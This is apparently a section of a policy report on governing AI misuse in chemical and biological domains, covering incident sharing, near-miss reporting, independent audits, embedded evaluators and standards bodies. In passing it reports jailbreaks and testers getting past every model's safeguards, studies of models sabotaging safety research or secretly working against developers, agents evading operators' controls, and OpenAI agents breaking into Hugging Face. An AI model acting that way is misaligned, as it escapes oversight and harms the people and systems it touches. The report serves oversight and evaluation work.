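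### What a shared reporting body would need

Suppliers would first have to agree on reporting categories. If one company reports every blocked prompt and another reports only suspected terrorists, an analyst can learn very little from their combined reports. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes ongoing information sharing between companies from formal reports to an authority, and warns that vague definitions of an incident lead to inconsistent reports and make the important ones hard to find.

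Companies would also need legal protection. The Forum says they share less when they fear penalties, lawsuits or losing an advantage to a competitor. One proposal from the Federation of American Scientists calls for a new biosecurity agency that would develop "no-fault" reporting of suspicious DNA orders. Harvard's Belfer Center published a stricter proposal under which DNA companies would have to report customers who failed legitimacy checks, and a central system would look for orders split between suppliers. The two approaches are compatible, since a law can require a report and also protect the company that makes it.

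Privacy is harder to protect, because a central record of what scientists ask and buy would attract thieves. Companies could instead compare encrypted customer identifiers and reveal details only when several companies had flagged the same person. This would protect most honest customers, but it would miss anyone who used a different identity with each supplier, as the operator in the chikungunya case might well have done.

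Someone also has to receive the reports and be able to act on them. Experts at a workshop described by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) complained that responsibility for these risks is fragmented across agencies, jurisdictions and private companies. The receiving body would need biologists, chemists and investigators, as well as partners abroad. Some suspicious users work for state institutions, and reporting them to that state's police may achieve nothing. RAND found that several of its nine measures lose their effectiveness if the United States acts alone.

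### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The closest existing arrangement is a voluntary agreement that the Frontier Model Forum's members signed in March 2025. The participants are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists what they may exchange: vulnerabilities such as jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards), threats to the models, and dangerous capabilities, including CBRN ones. Recipients may use the information only for safety and security, for example to improve monitoring or design tests. The Forum also set up legal arrangements to protect trade secrets and comply with competition law.

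According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, and have used shared information to develop guidance and test data on dual-use prompts. The Forum says this has led to concrete improvements, but outsiders cannot verify the claim because it has published no count of warnings shared or attacks prevented.

The agreement was designed mainly to protect models. It defines threats as attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it. Someone with an ordinary account who asks about a toxin, gets refused and leaves has done neither, so it's unclear whether members would share that person's details under the agreement. Anthropic did share findings from its biological cases with other AI companies, so they seem to have some way of sharing such information, but they did so case by case, without a system for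 finding the same customer at several suppliers.

The other gap is membership. Grok and DeepSeek, two of the six tools that former Boko Haram members named, come from companies outside the Forum. DNA companies and chemical suppliers don't take part either. The Forum plans to try sharing with other AI developers first, and is exploring exchanges with governments.

### Incident reporting in the chemical industry

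The chemical industry has binding rules on reporting accidents. AI developers are beginning to face legal deadlines for reporting the most serious incidents (see "Meeting legal duties with voluntary standards"), but the chemical rules also require companies to learn from some events that harmed nobody.

| Rule | Who must act | How fast | Who investigates |
|---|---|---|---|
| US accidental release reporting | The site's owner or operator, after a release that causes death, serious injury or substantial property damage | Within 8 hours | The Chemical Safety Board may open an independent investigation |
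| US process safety management | An employer with large quantities of highly hazardous chemicals, after a catastrophic release or an event that could reasonably have led to one | Must begin investigating within 48 hours | The employer's own team, which keeps its report for five years |
| EU Seveso III Directive | The site's operator, after a major accident | As soon as practicable | National authorities, which send details of serious accidents to the European Commission |

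The Chemical Safety Board cannot issue fines, which makes it easier to concentrate on the causes of accidents. The Trump administration proposed abolishing the board in 2025. The second US rule is closer to what AI lacks because it covers near misses, although the reports normally stay with the company. The European Commission publishes accident reports, with names removed, in its eMARS database, and national authorities can add near misses that hold useful technical lessons.

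These rules deal mostly with accidents, and a company can report a leaking valve without worrying that an attacker will copy what the report describes. The EU's rules on explosives precursors are a better comparison for deliberate misuse. They require sellers to report suspicious transactions within 24 hours, even if they refused the sale. An AI developer that refuses a suspicious customer can usually close the account without telling anyone.

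### Near misses in AI

There appears to be no database of AI near misses in hazardous domains. General collections, such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, rely heavily on news reports, so they would probably never record a case in which a model gave a user dangerous instructions and the developer quietly fixed the fault. The Frontier Model Forum recommends keeping near-miss reporting voluntary, because compulsory reporting of every worrying signal could overwhelm the authorities and discourage companies from sharing early warnings. In August 2026, Sudarshan and Hersman called for a registry of biological incidents, which is still only a proposal.

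A near-miss database would first need a definition narrower than "blocked request", because most blocked requests are harmless. It could count a near miss when a model gave a hazardous answer that its safeguards should have stopped, or when a banned user regained access, whether or not anyone was hurt. Confidential reports could record the type of hazard, which safeguard failed, how the developer discovered the failure and how long it took to fix. They would not need to include the dangerous answer or the user's name. Similarly, NASA has collected confidential aviation safety reports on behalf of the US aviation regulator since 1976, so that pilots can admit mistakes to someone other than the agency that licenses them.

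## Independent checks: who audits and with what authority

Almost everything outsiders know about a developer's thresholds, tests and safeguards comes from the developer. An audit, meaning an examination by an independent party against stated criteria, would let outsiders rely less on the developer's own account. In AI, people use "audit" for four kinds of check, and many of these checks have no stated criteria.

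Independent auditors can test what a model can do and how hard its safeguards are to get past. They can also check whether a company follows its own safety framework, which is a compliance check, or whether it meets a standard that someone else wrote, which is certification.

| Kind of check | Who does it now | Access | Who pays | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing the model | US and British government institutes, SecureBio, METR | The model, often before release and without safeguards | Governments, donors or the developer | Selected results, sometimes only with the developer's approval |
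| Testing the safeguards | The same two institutes, and red teams that developers hire | The protected model, sometimes with details of its defences | Governments or the developer | Often only the developer's summary |
| Checking compliance with the company's framework | METR and SecureBio at Anthropic, in part | Internal documents, written answers, some staff | Donors, in METR's case | Reviews, with possible redactions |
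| Certifying conformity to an outside standard | Certification bodies, against ISO/IEC 42001 | Management records and staff | The company seeking the certificate | A certificate, rarely the full findings |

Auditors, testers and certifiers can reach different verdicts on the same facts. Suppose a company promises in its framework that its safeguards will stop at least 80% of attempts to get help with a weapon, and they stop 82%. A compliance auditor would pass the company. A safeguards tester would report that almost one attempt in five succeeded, and a certifier might confirm only that the company has a procedure for measuring that rate.

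### Government testers

By May 5, 2026, the US government's testing centre, CAISI, had agreements with five AI developers. It signed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that day, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI were announced in August 2024 and have since been renegotiated to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.

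CAISI can test models before release, and developers frequently give it versions with reduced or no safeguards. By May, it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. The agreements also allow evaluators from across government to test models in classified environments, so they can use information about attackers that companies lack.

The public learns little from this work. NIST's announcement did not list the 40 evaluations or give a pass mark. It described any resulting product improvements as voluntary and mentioned no power to delay a release. CAISI is also the industry's main point of contact in the US government, so it needs to stay on good terms with the companies it tests.

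The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that also relies on voluntary access, publishes more of its methods. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institute tested four named models for a tendency to sabotage safety research. Each model acted as a research assistant in a simulated AI company. The study does not cover chemistry or biology, but it shows that a government tester can publicly name models and explain its methods.

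The institute has published less detailed results on biological safeguards. It reported in December 2025 that its experts took about 10 minutes to find a general way past one model's safeguards, and more than seven hours to find one for a model released six months later. They eventually got past the safeguards of every system they tested.

Results like these depend on how many attempts the tester makes. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*, looked at prompt injection, in which an attacker uses specially designed inputs to get around safeguards. Attackers succeeded about half the time when they had ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, the success rate for a single attempt would be:

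1 − 0.5^(1/10) ≈ 6.7%

A company could truthfully report either 7% or 50% for the same safeguard. An auditor therefore has to state the number of attempts, and preferably the testers' skill and the hours they spent.

### Specialist evaluators

SecureBio is the most prominent outside evaluator for biology. Besides testing GPT-6.2 Astra for OpenAI, it has published a pilot review of Anthropic's previous risk report and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August 2026 report, according to a Reuters story carried by NDTV as *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

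METR mostly studies what AI systems can do autonomously, but its contracts are unusually well documented. METR (2026) disclosed that it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post. OpenAI gave it good technical access, including to a version without safeguards and to the model's raw reasoning. Readers can judge the methods METR described but can't know what it would have written without the approval requirement.

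METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports come closer to a compliance check. For a 2025 pilot, METR (2025) used internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) drew on five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public report, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tries to mark which conclusions depend on evidence readers can't see, so readers who don't trust METR can discount them.

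These arrangements have become more formal. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* describes METR's earlier work with Anthropic and OpenAI as informal pilots, for which the companies provided some non-public access and computing credits.

Funding for independent evaluators is still unsettled. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. Grants free an evaluator from having to please a client, but few evaluators can expect to raise that much. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, argued in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) that the field needs a viable business model. If developers both choose and directly pay their evaluators, an evaluator that reports too many problems may lose its next contract.

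### What happened to the September 2026 pledge

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would verify that Anthropic followed its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. By December, Anthropic had largely kept this promise with one evaluator, while OpenAI had started a much narrower arrangement.

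Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators*, on October 15, 2026, that METR had begun work. NDTV reported that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers.

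These terms apparently resulted from hard bargaining. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers published, because they feared losing trade secrets.

Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators, and METR is in the highest. SecureBio is in the lowest, where evaluators do narrowly defined work and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic's only named specialist in biological weapons therefore has the weakest rights. A biology review could reveal dangerous details, which justifies redacting them but not giving Anthropic approval over SecureBio's conclusions. Anthropic has said it will consider expanding SecureBio's rights after the current review.

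OpenAI named four assessors on November 16, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* described their tasks:

- **Apollo Research** examines whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- **Goodfire** analyses models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.
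- **METR** assesses alignment (whether models do what their developers intend) and monitoring, concentrating on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- **Transluce** reviews OpenAI's own alignment tests.

None of these tasks is about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, so the new programme does not check OpenAI's biological thresholds or its vetting of GPT-Rosalind customers. OpenAI's choice is understandable after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July.

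*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of Transluce's pilot. Transluce's staff get six weeks on site from early December, with access to a handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing and equipment. OpenAI approves the individual staff members and decides on requests for more access. It can also ask for redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce wrote that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access, so this part of OpenAI's programme does not meet Altman's pledge.

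Two of Transluce's terms are worth copying. Transluce will publish which access requests OpenAI declined and how those refusals affected its conclusions. It will also give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone other than the company's managers will see everything Transluce found.

Critics have focused on the programme's limits. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI selects which employees Apollo may speak to and that METR's assessment will be less extensive than it had proposed. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor can read the company's internal messages, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).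 OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the programme does not meet Altman's commitment.

Assessors also need employees who feel free to talk to them. OpenAI fired three employees in October, and two of them believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, CNBC reported. OpenAI disputed this and said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information. One of the dismissed employees said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

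Even full access would not give an evaluator authority over a company. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued that METR has too few staff, has close social ties to AI companies, and has only powers that Anthropic can revoke. METR has disclosed the social ties. Bank supervisors, to whom Amodei had compared embedded evaluators, have more authority because a bank can't send them away and their agency can impose penalties. The October terms, which came after Gyges wrote, answer part of the objection because an evaluator that can publish without permission can embarrass a company, though it still can't stop a release.

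The shortage of staff may be harder to fix. Two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit spent a total of six days on site investigating the Hugging Face attack. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

### Scoring what the frameworks promise

Outsiders can read a company's safety framework without any special access. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment, and governance. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention and 100% on one it covers in exemplary detail. Firm commitments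 score higher than phrases such as "may consider".

Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. The researchers deliberately measured against an ideal, so Anthropic's score doesn't mean it missed two-thirds of what was achievable. Their more useful comparison is with a hypothetical company that adopted the best existing provision for each criterion from the twelve frameworks. It would score 54%, three times the median.

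Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, so an auditor would often have no clear limit to check against.

Small differences between companies' scores mean little. Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while another rating, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta only 5%. If all 65 criteria carried equal weight, moving one from "partially addressed" (25%) to "moderately addressed" (50%) would add about 0.4 points to a company's total, so a few such judgements could reverse the order of Meta and Google DeepMind. Stelling and colleagues published their reasoning for all 780 scores, so readers can check them. They also disclosed that their organisation, SaferAI, had helped to write the framework of G42, which came third.

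The scores rate companies' written frameworks rather than their conduct, so a careful company with a vague framework can score worse than a careless one with an impressive framework. xAI's framework, for example, promised to share evaluation results, but the company released Grok 4 without a model card. The scores also don't show whether a promised process is any good, and a company could earn credit for setting a threshold that is far too high. Frameworks change too, and in February 2026 Anthropic replaced the version that Stelling and colleagues had scored.

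Checking conduct requires records, though an auditor doesn't have to read all of them. Suppose an auditor randomly selects 59 flagged conversations and finds that staff handled every one according to the company's rules. If staff mishandled 5% of all flagged conversations, the chance of such a clean sample would be:

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 4.8%

The auditor could be about 95% confident that the true rate of mishandling was below 5%. This is ordinary auditing, and it requires little more virology than is needed to understand the conversations. But the company must let the auditor choose the sample.

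### The auditor laws and the White House Accord

Illinois SB 315 requires annual audits of the AI developers it covers, starting in 2028. A company can't cancel an audit that the law requires, which solves one problem with the embedded evaluators. How much the audits reveal will depend on their criteria. If auditors only compare a company's conduct with its own framework, the company can make the audit easier to pass by promising less in that framework.

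AI also changes a lot in a year. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and had outsiders testing GPT-6.2 Astra by the end of the year. An annual audit works well for examining how a company makes decisions, but each major model needs its own tests of capabilities and safeguards.

California's AB 1405 provides for a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. This makes it easier to find out who an auditor is and whether anyone has complained about them. But registration doesn't prove competence, and an expert in auditing hiring software for bias, for example, may know nothing about toxins.

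Under SB 813, as introduced in California in 2025, the state would approve private organisations to certify AI developers, and certification would help a developer defend itself in some lawsuits over harm. Developers would have a strong financial reason to seek certification, but also a reason to choose the most lenient certifier. The state would therefore have to withdraw approval from organisations that certified unsafe companies.

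The White House Accord of September 2026 is voluntary. In it, President Trump encouraged AI companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", CNBC reported. Anthropic and OpenAI both signed, and OpenAI has presented its four assessors as part of how it meets the commitment. Mowshowitz finds this claim plausible. The accord requires little, since "auditor or evaluator" could cover any of the four kinds of check, and a company could satisfy the wording without having anyone examine its chemical or biological safeguards.

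### Accreditation

In most countries, a national accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain, examines whether laboratories and certification bodies are competent and impartial. The international standards for these assessments include ISO/IEC 17025, which covers testing laboratories, and ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, which covers organisations that certify AI management systems. Neither standard was written to show whether an evaluator can recognise dangerous advice about a virus.

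Examiners commonly check a laboratory by sending it samples whose contents they already know. The OPCW designates a laboratory to analyse samples from chemical weapons inspections only if the laboratory is accredited and has done well in repeated tests of this kind. AI evaluators could be tested in a similar way, by giving them a model with planted weaknesses and counting how many they find.

Such a test would need many planted weaknesses. If an evaluator found 8 out of 10, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%. If it found 80 out of 100, the range would narrow to about 71% to 87%. Few people could design those 100 weaknesses, because designers must understand pathogens or toxic chemicals, know how attackers might use a model, and have no ties to the developer. Many people who meet the first two requirements already work for AI companies or advise them. An accreditor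 would need equally knowledgeable people from the same small group to judge the evaluators.

Secrecy causes a second difficulty. Without security clearance, an evaluator can't run a classified test and an accreditor can't judge whether it is realistic. Government testers can run it, but outsiders then have to trust the government's account of its own work.

The test material is hazardous. A good set of questions shows which steps matter, and the answers of a model without safeguards may be more dangerous still. Each additional organisation that stores this material is another place it could leak from. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole an access key for public models, and later probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but an evaluator holding biological weapons tests would be a more attractive target.

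Splitting the work would help. Ordinary accredited auditors could check records, vetting decisions and incident reports, much as third parties certify management systems under the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. A few cleared teams could test models and safeguards for the worst hazards. CAISI or its British counterpart could examine those teams in a secure facility by planting weaknesses for them to find, and publish only which teams passed and for which hazards.

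### An audit checklist

This checklist for chemical, biological and other hazardous domains combines all four kinds of check, so a developer would probably need more than one auditor to complete it. Existing evaluators' published terms cover only parts of it.

| What the auditor checks | Evidence that would satisfy it |
|---|---|
| 1. Scope | A statement of which kinds of check the audit includes, and whether it covers chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive hazards, each listed separately |
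| 2. Independence | Published details of who chose and paid the auditor, and of any shares, job offers or close personal ties |
| 3. Competence | Relevant qualifications for each hazard, and results from a blind test with planted weaknesses |
| 4. Access | A log of every model, document and interview requested, showing what the developer refused and why |
| 5. Capability tests | Results from a version without safeguards, with sample sizes, human baselines, tools and margins of error |
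| 6. Threshold decision | A dated record from before release showing who decided, on what evidence, and why they departed from any literal wording |
| 7. Safeguards | Detection and false-positive rates on secret questions that the auditor chose, with the number of attempts and hours of expert attack |
| 8. Vetting and monitoring | A random sample of approvals, rejections and flagged accounts, traced from the first request or alert to the final decision |
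| 9. Incidents and repairs | A complete list of incidents and near misses, with a retest showing that each repair worked |
| 10. Reporting and follow-up | A public report with its redactions marked, an unredacted copy for a regulator or independent board committee, deadlines for repairs, and a list of changes that require a new audit |

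## Who writes common standards

Auditors need criteria written by someone other than the company they are auditing. A consensus standard for hazardous domains would provide these criteria, and at least seven existing bodies could plausibly write or contribute to one. These bodies differ in how fast they work, how much chemistry and biology they know, and how much they depend on the companies whose models the standard would cover.

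### From proposal to publication

ISO and IEC, the international bodies behind ISO/IEC 42001, develop AI standards through a joint subcommittee called SC 42. Its voting members are national standards bodies, each with one vote. More than 35 national bodies and over 250 experts attended its April 2026 meeting, one of two full meetings a year, according to IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026).

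| Stage | What happens | Usual time |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Members vote on whether to start, and several must promise to send experts | 12-week ballot |
| Working draft | The experts write the text | Several months to over a year |
| Committee draft | National bodies comment and the experts revise, sometimes more than once | At least 8 weeks per round |
| Enquiry | All national members can vote and comment on the full draft | 12-week ballot |
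| Final approval | Members vote yes or no | 8-week ballot |
| Publication | ISO and IEC edit and publish the text | A few weeks |

ISO defines consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition on important points, so a committee has to try to resolve serious objections, but one country can't veto a standard.

A standard that goes through every stage once spends at least 40 weeks in ballots and comment periods (12 + 8 + 12 + 8), even if nobody objects. ISO usually estimates that the whole process takes about three years.

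AI models change much faster than ISO writes standards. OpenAI released three versions of GPT-Rosalind between April and October 2026, or roughly one every three months. At that pace, it would release about a dozen versions in the time ISO takes to finish one standard.

ISO can move faster by publishing a technical specification or a workshop agreement, which require fewer ballots, or by taking an existing document straight to the enquiry stage. Government agencies can be faster still because they don't need members' votes. NIST held a workshop on AI incidents in May 2026 and by October had published ten voluntary practices with two US security agencies, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reported. The practices cover AI agents that get around their operators' controls during training or testing.

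The three-year process suits material that changes slowly, such as definitions, minimum sample sizes and the contents of a test report. Test questions and pass marks would probably have to go in a separate list that a smaller group could update between editions.

### Seven possible authors

The table describes each body's public work. SC 42's European counterpart is JTC 21, a joint committee of the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC. TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, also covers much of AI safety.

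| Body | Work on hazardous domains | Chemistry and biology expertise | Access to secret threat information | Independence from developers | Legal weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Briefs on biology, one update on nuclear security | Good in biology, little visible in chemistry | Members' own misuse data | None, since developers are its members | None |
| NIST and its AI centre | Draft AI 800-1, DualChem, a chemical and biological task group | Good, with help from other agencies | Yes, including classified testing | Fairly high, but it relies on voluntary access | Voluntary |
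| ISO/IEC SC 42 | General AI testing and management | Little of its own | None as a committee | Moderate, since national bodies vote but company staff help write drafts | Voluntary unless a law or contract requires it |
| CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 | Mainly standards for "high-risk" uses such as recruitment | Little of its own | None as a committee | Moderate, for the same reason | Potentially strong under EU law |
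| MLCommons | AILuminate, with one category for all CBRNE weapons | Some, through outside contributors | None known | Limited, since developers are members | None |
| OPCW | Customer checks for chemical sales, a working group on AI | Excellent in chemistry, limited to toxins in biology | Confidential declarations and inspection results | High, since it answers to states | The treaty is binding, the guidelines are not |
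| China's TC260 | Refusal tests, a governance framework that names weapons risks | Mainly cybersecurity and content control | Unclear from public documents | State-led, with companies helping to write drafts | Formally voluntary, but regulators rely on it |

The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit funded by its member companies, is the most productive of these bodies. Amazon and Meta joined its four founders in May 2024. The Forum lists 18 issue briefs, five technical reports and one research update from October 2023 to July 2026. It also runs a fund for outside safety research, which has made grants on biological risks.

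But four of the Forum's five biology briefs have "preliminary" in the title, and the list includes no final version of any of them. The Forum also isn't a recognised standards body, so a university or a chemical company has no vote on what it publishes. Its briefs could be the basis for a standard that another organisation approves.

NIST has the best combination of expertise and secret information. It says its AI centre brings together specialists from across government in the TRAINS Taskforce, who regularly give feedback on the centre's model evaluations. NIST also has a consortium of companies, universities and other organisations, which it relaunched in 2026 with a task group on chemical and biological security. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026), that group's job is to share insights on measurement. A different group writes "zero drafts",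 early versions of standards that NIST hands to private standards bodies to finish.

A zero draft on chemical and biological testing would be an obvious next step. NIST could write it with advice from people who have seen the classified material and pass on only the parts that are safe to publish. The consortium would have to become more open, though. It had grown to about 280 members by the relaunch, but FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* pointed out that NIST had not published records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments.

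SC 42, the ISO/IEC committee on AI, has a suitable procedure for writing common standards but lacks the necessary expertise in biology. Most of ISO's biologists work in other committees, including the biotechnology committee that wrote ISO 20688-2 on synthetic DNA. ISO allows committees to form joint working groups, so it could bring AI experts and biologists together without creating a new body. Keeping sensitive information secret would be harder, because every draft goes to national standards bodies, including those of the United States and China.

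JTC 21 is writing standards to support the EU's AI Act. The European Commission requested them in 2023, and the committee missed the April 2025 deadline. The request covers systems used in areas such as hiring, education and credit, but not the weapons knowledge of general-purpose models. Once the EU formally recognises a European standard, companies that follow it can gain a legal advantage (see "Meeting legal duties with voluntary standards").

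The OPCW is the most independent of the seven, and it has decades of experience in verifying what states and companies do with dangerous chemicals. It could credibly write the chemical part of a standard, although its staff have much less experience with language models. Biology has no equivalent body. The Biological Weapons Convention has a support unit of only a few people and no inspectors, so another organization would have to write an international standard on biological outputs.

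### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows

The audit for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has two stages. Auditors first read the company's documents and then check whether staff follow them. The certificate usually lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year.

The auditors look for an AI policy, named responsibilities, risk assessments, assessments of how the AI affects people, internal audits and a process for correcting failures. An annex lists 38 controls, and the company can leave some out if it justifies doing so. The company also chooses which products and departments the certificate covers, so a reader has to check the scope before drawing conclusions about a particular model.

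ISO/IEC 42001 contains no list of dangerous requests and no minimum rate for stopping them. Suppose one certified developer requires its safeguards to stop 99% of requests for help with chemical weapons, and another requires 60%. Both could keep their certificates if each measures and records its rate and meets its own target. The auditor would look at how each company chose its target and might never test either model.

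Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained a certificate. The certificate is reasonable evidence that the company assigns responsibility for AI risks and keeps records of its decisions. Those records would help a later auditor find out who decided that a model was below a threshold, and on what evidence.

### Whether a standard on hazardous outputs exists

Outsiders can't easily tell whether anyone is drafting a consensus standard for AI models' chemical or biological outputs, because committees usually share early drafts only with their members and many countries have their own AI committees. The best-known published standards do not limit such outputs, but a lesser-known national standard or an early draft could.

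The closest known international draft is ISO/IEC 42119-8, which Singapore proposed and SC 42 considered in April 2026. It would standardise ways of testing generative AI, including benchmarks and red teaming, so that different organisations can reproduce and compare results. If it takes the usual three years, it will appear in 2029.

GovAI found that developers in Europe test biological risks with different methods and baselines. ISO/IEC 42119-8 would address part of this problem, but a general testing standard probably wouldn't specify how skilled a "novice" is or how many hazardous answers are too many. GovAI also found that developers consider the risks of trusted access programmes less consistently than those of ordinary public release. A standard written for public chatbots could also overlook the risks of these programmes.

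China has already published numerical thresholds for refusals. Under a technical document that TC260 issued in 2024, assessors draw at least 300 questions from a bank that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. They also draw at least 300 questions from a bank of acceptable ones, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of those. A national standard on the same subject, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025.

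TC260 sets both a minimum for blocking and a maximum for false positives, which none of the voluntary Western documents does. But the questions a model should refuse are mainly about political content and discrimination. The 2024 document mentioned chemical and biological weapons only as a broader danger for companies to watch. The sample is also fairly small. If a model refused 95% of 300 questions, the margin of error would be about 2.5 percentage points, which is a lot when the hazard is a mass-casualty weapon.

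A chemical and biological version could keep this structure and replace the questions. The hard part would be agreeing on which questions go in the harmless bank, because a question about the lethality of a pesticide might belong in either bank.

### The UK AI Biosecurity Lab

The British government announced a new AI Biosecurity Lab in October 2026. The government says the Lab will use AI to detect biological threats earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments (republished in The St Kitts Nevis Observer as *Great Britain*). The Lab will be an independent non-profit organisation with a scientific advisory committee.

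That description gives the Lab no role in writing standards or testing developers' safeguards. The Hindustan Times went further than the government's text, writing that one of the Lab's two objectives is to make sure AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon. The details may still change. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* noted that the government had so far explained little about the Lab's remit and operations.

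The government is providing £100 million. OpenAI has promised £100 million in computing and model credits, along with access to its most capable relevant models through its biodefence programme. Anthropic has promised up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support. Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research, a British company that builds AI models for biology, will contribute research help and access to models. At their stated value, the OpenAI and Anthropic contributions make up as much as two-thirds of the £300 million.

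That share overstates the two companies' financial power over the Lab. Credits can't pay salaries or rent, so running costs will have to come from public money or from the philanthropic donations the government hopes to attract. A credit also presumably costs a developer less than its face value. But the Lab plans to build its research around frontier models, and it would have trouble replacing them if a company withdrew access. It is unclear from the government's description whether a company can do that.

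The Lab's corporate support poses little problem for vaccine research, where the companies and the public want roughly the same thing. But it would create a serious conflict of interest if the Lab began setting capability thresholds or judging safeguards, because the Lab would be assessing its two largest corporate supporters. The government could avoid this by leaving those tasks to the AI Security Institute, which received an extra £120 million in the same package. The institute also depends on companies for access to models, but it depends less on their credits.

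*UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) reports that Britain wants to act as an "honest broker" in monitoring and regulating AI. It also quotes praise for the Lab from Matt Clifford, who was previously the prime minister's AI adviser and now leads international affairs at Anthropic. Such moves between government and industry are common where few people have the right expertise, and they don't show that anyone acted improperly. But they make it more important to publish the terms of the companies' contributions, including who can end them and whether the Lab may criticise a donor's model.

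### Industry speed and public legitimacy

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning their own standards body, which could move faster than any formal committee. OpenAI confirmed on September 15, 2026 that it was working with the other two on the body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the companies hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It had apparently not launched by early December.

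Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted federal oversight. That plan stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it, according to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese account of The Information's report. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved.

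The authority would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, define how companies should carry out their existing voluntary commitments, and set qualifications for auditors. None of these tasks is specific to chemistry or biology. The organisers have not decided whether the authority should also test models itself. Some of them think NIST's centre has too few resources for the growing amount of testing, but they have not worked out how the two bodies would divide the work.

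*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) explains that the three companies based the plan on FINRA, the industry-funded body that regulates US brokerage firms. The comparison leaves out the government backing that gives FINRA much of its authority. US law requires most brokers that deal with the public to join FINRA, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves its rules and can overturn its penalties. An AI company could presumably decline to join the new authority, and nobody has yet explained what would happen to a member that broke its rules.

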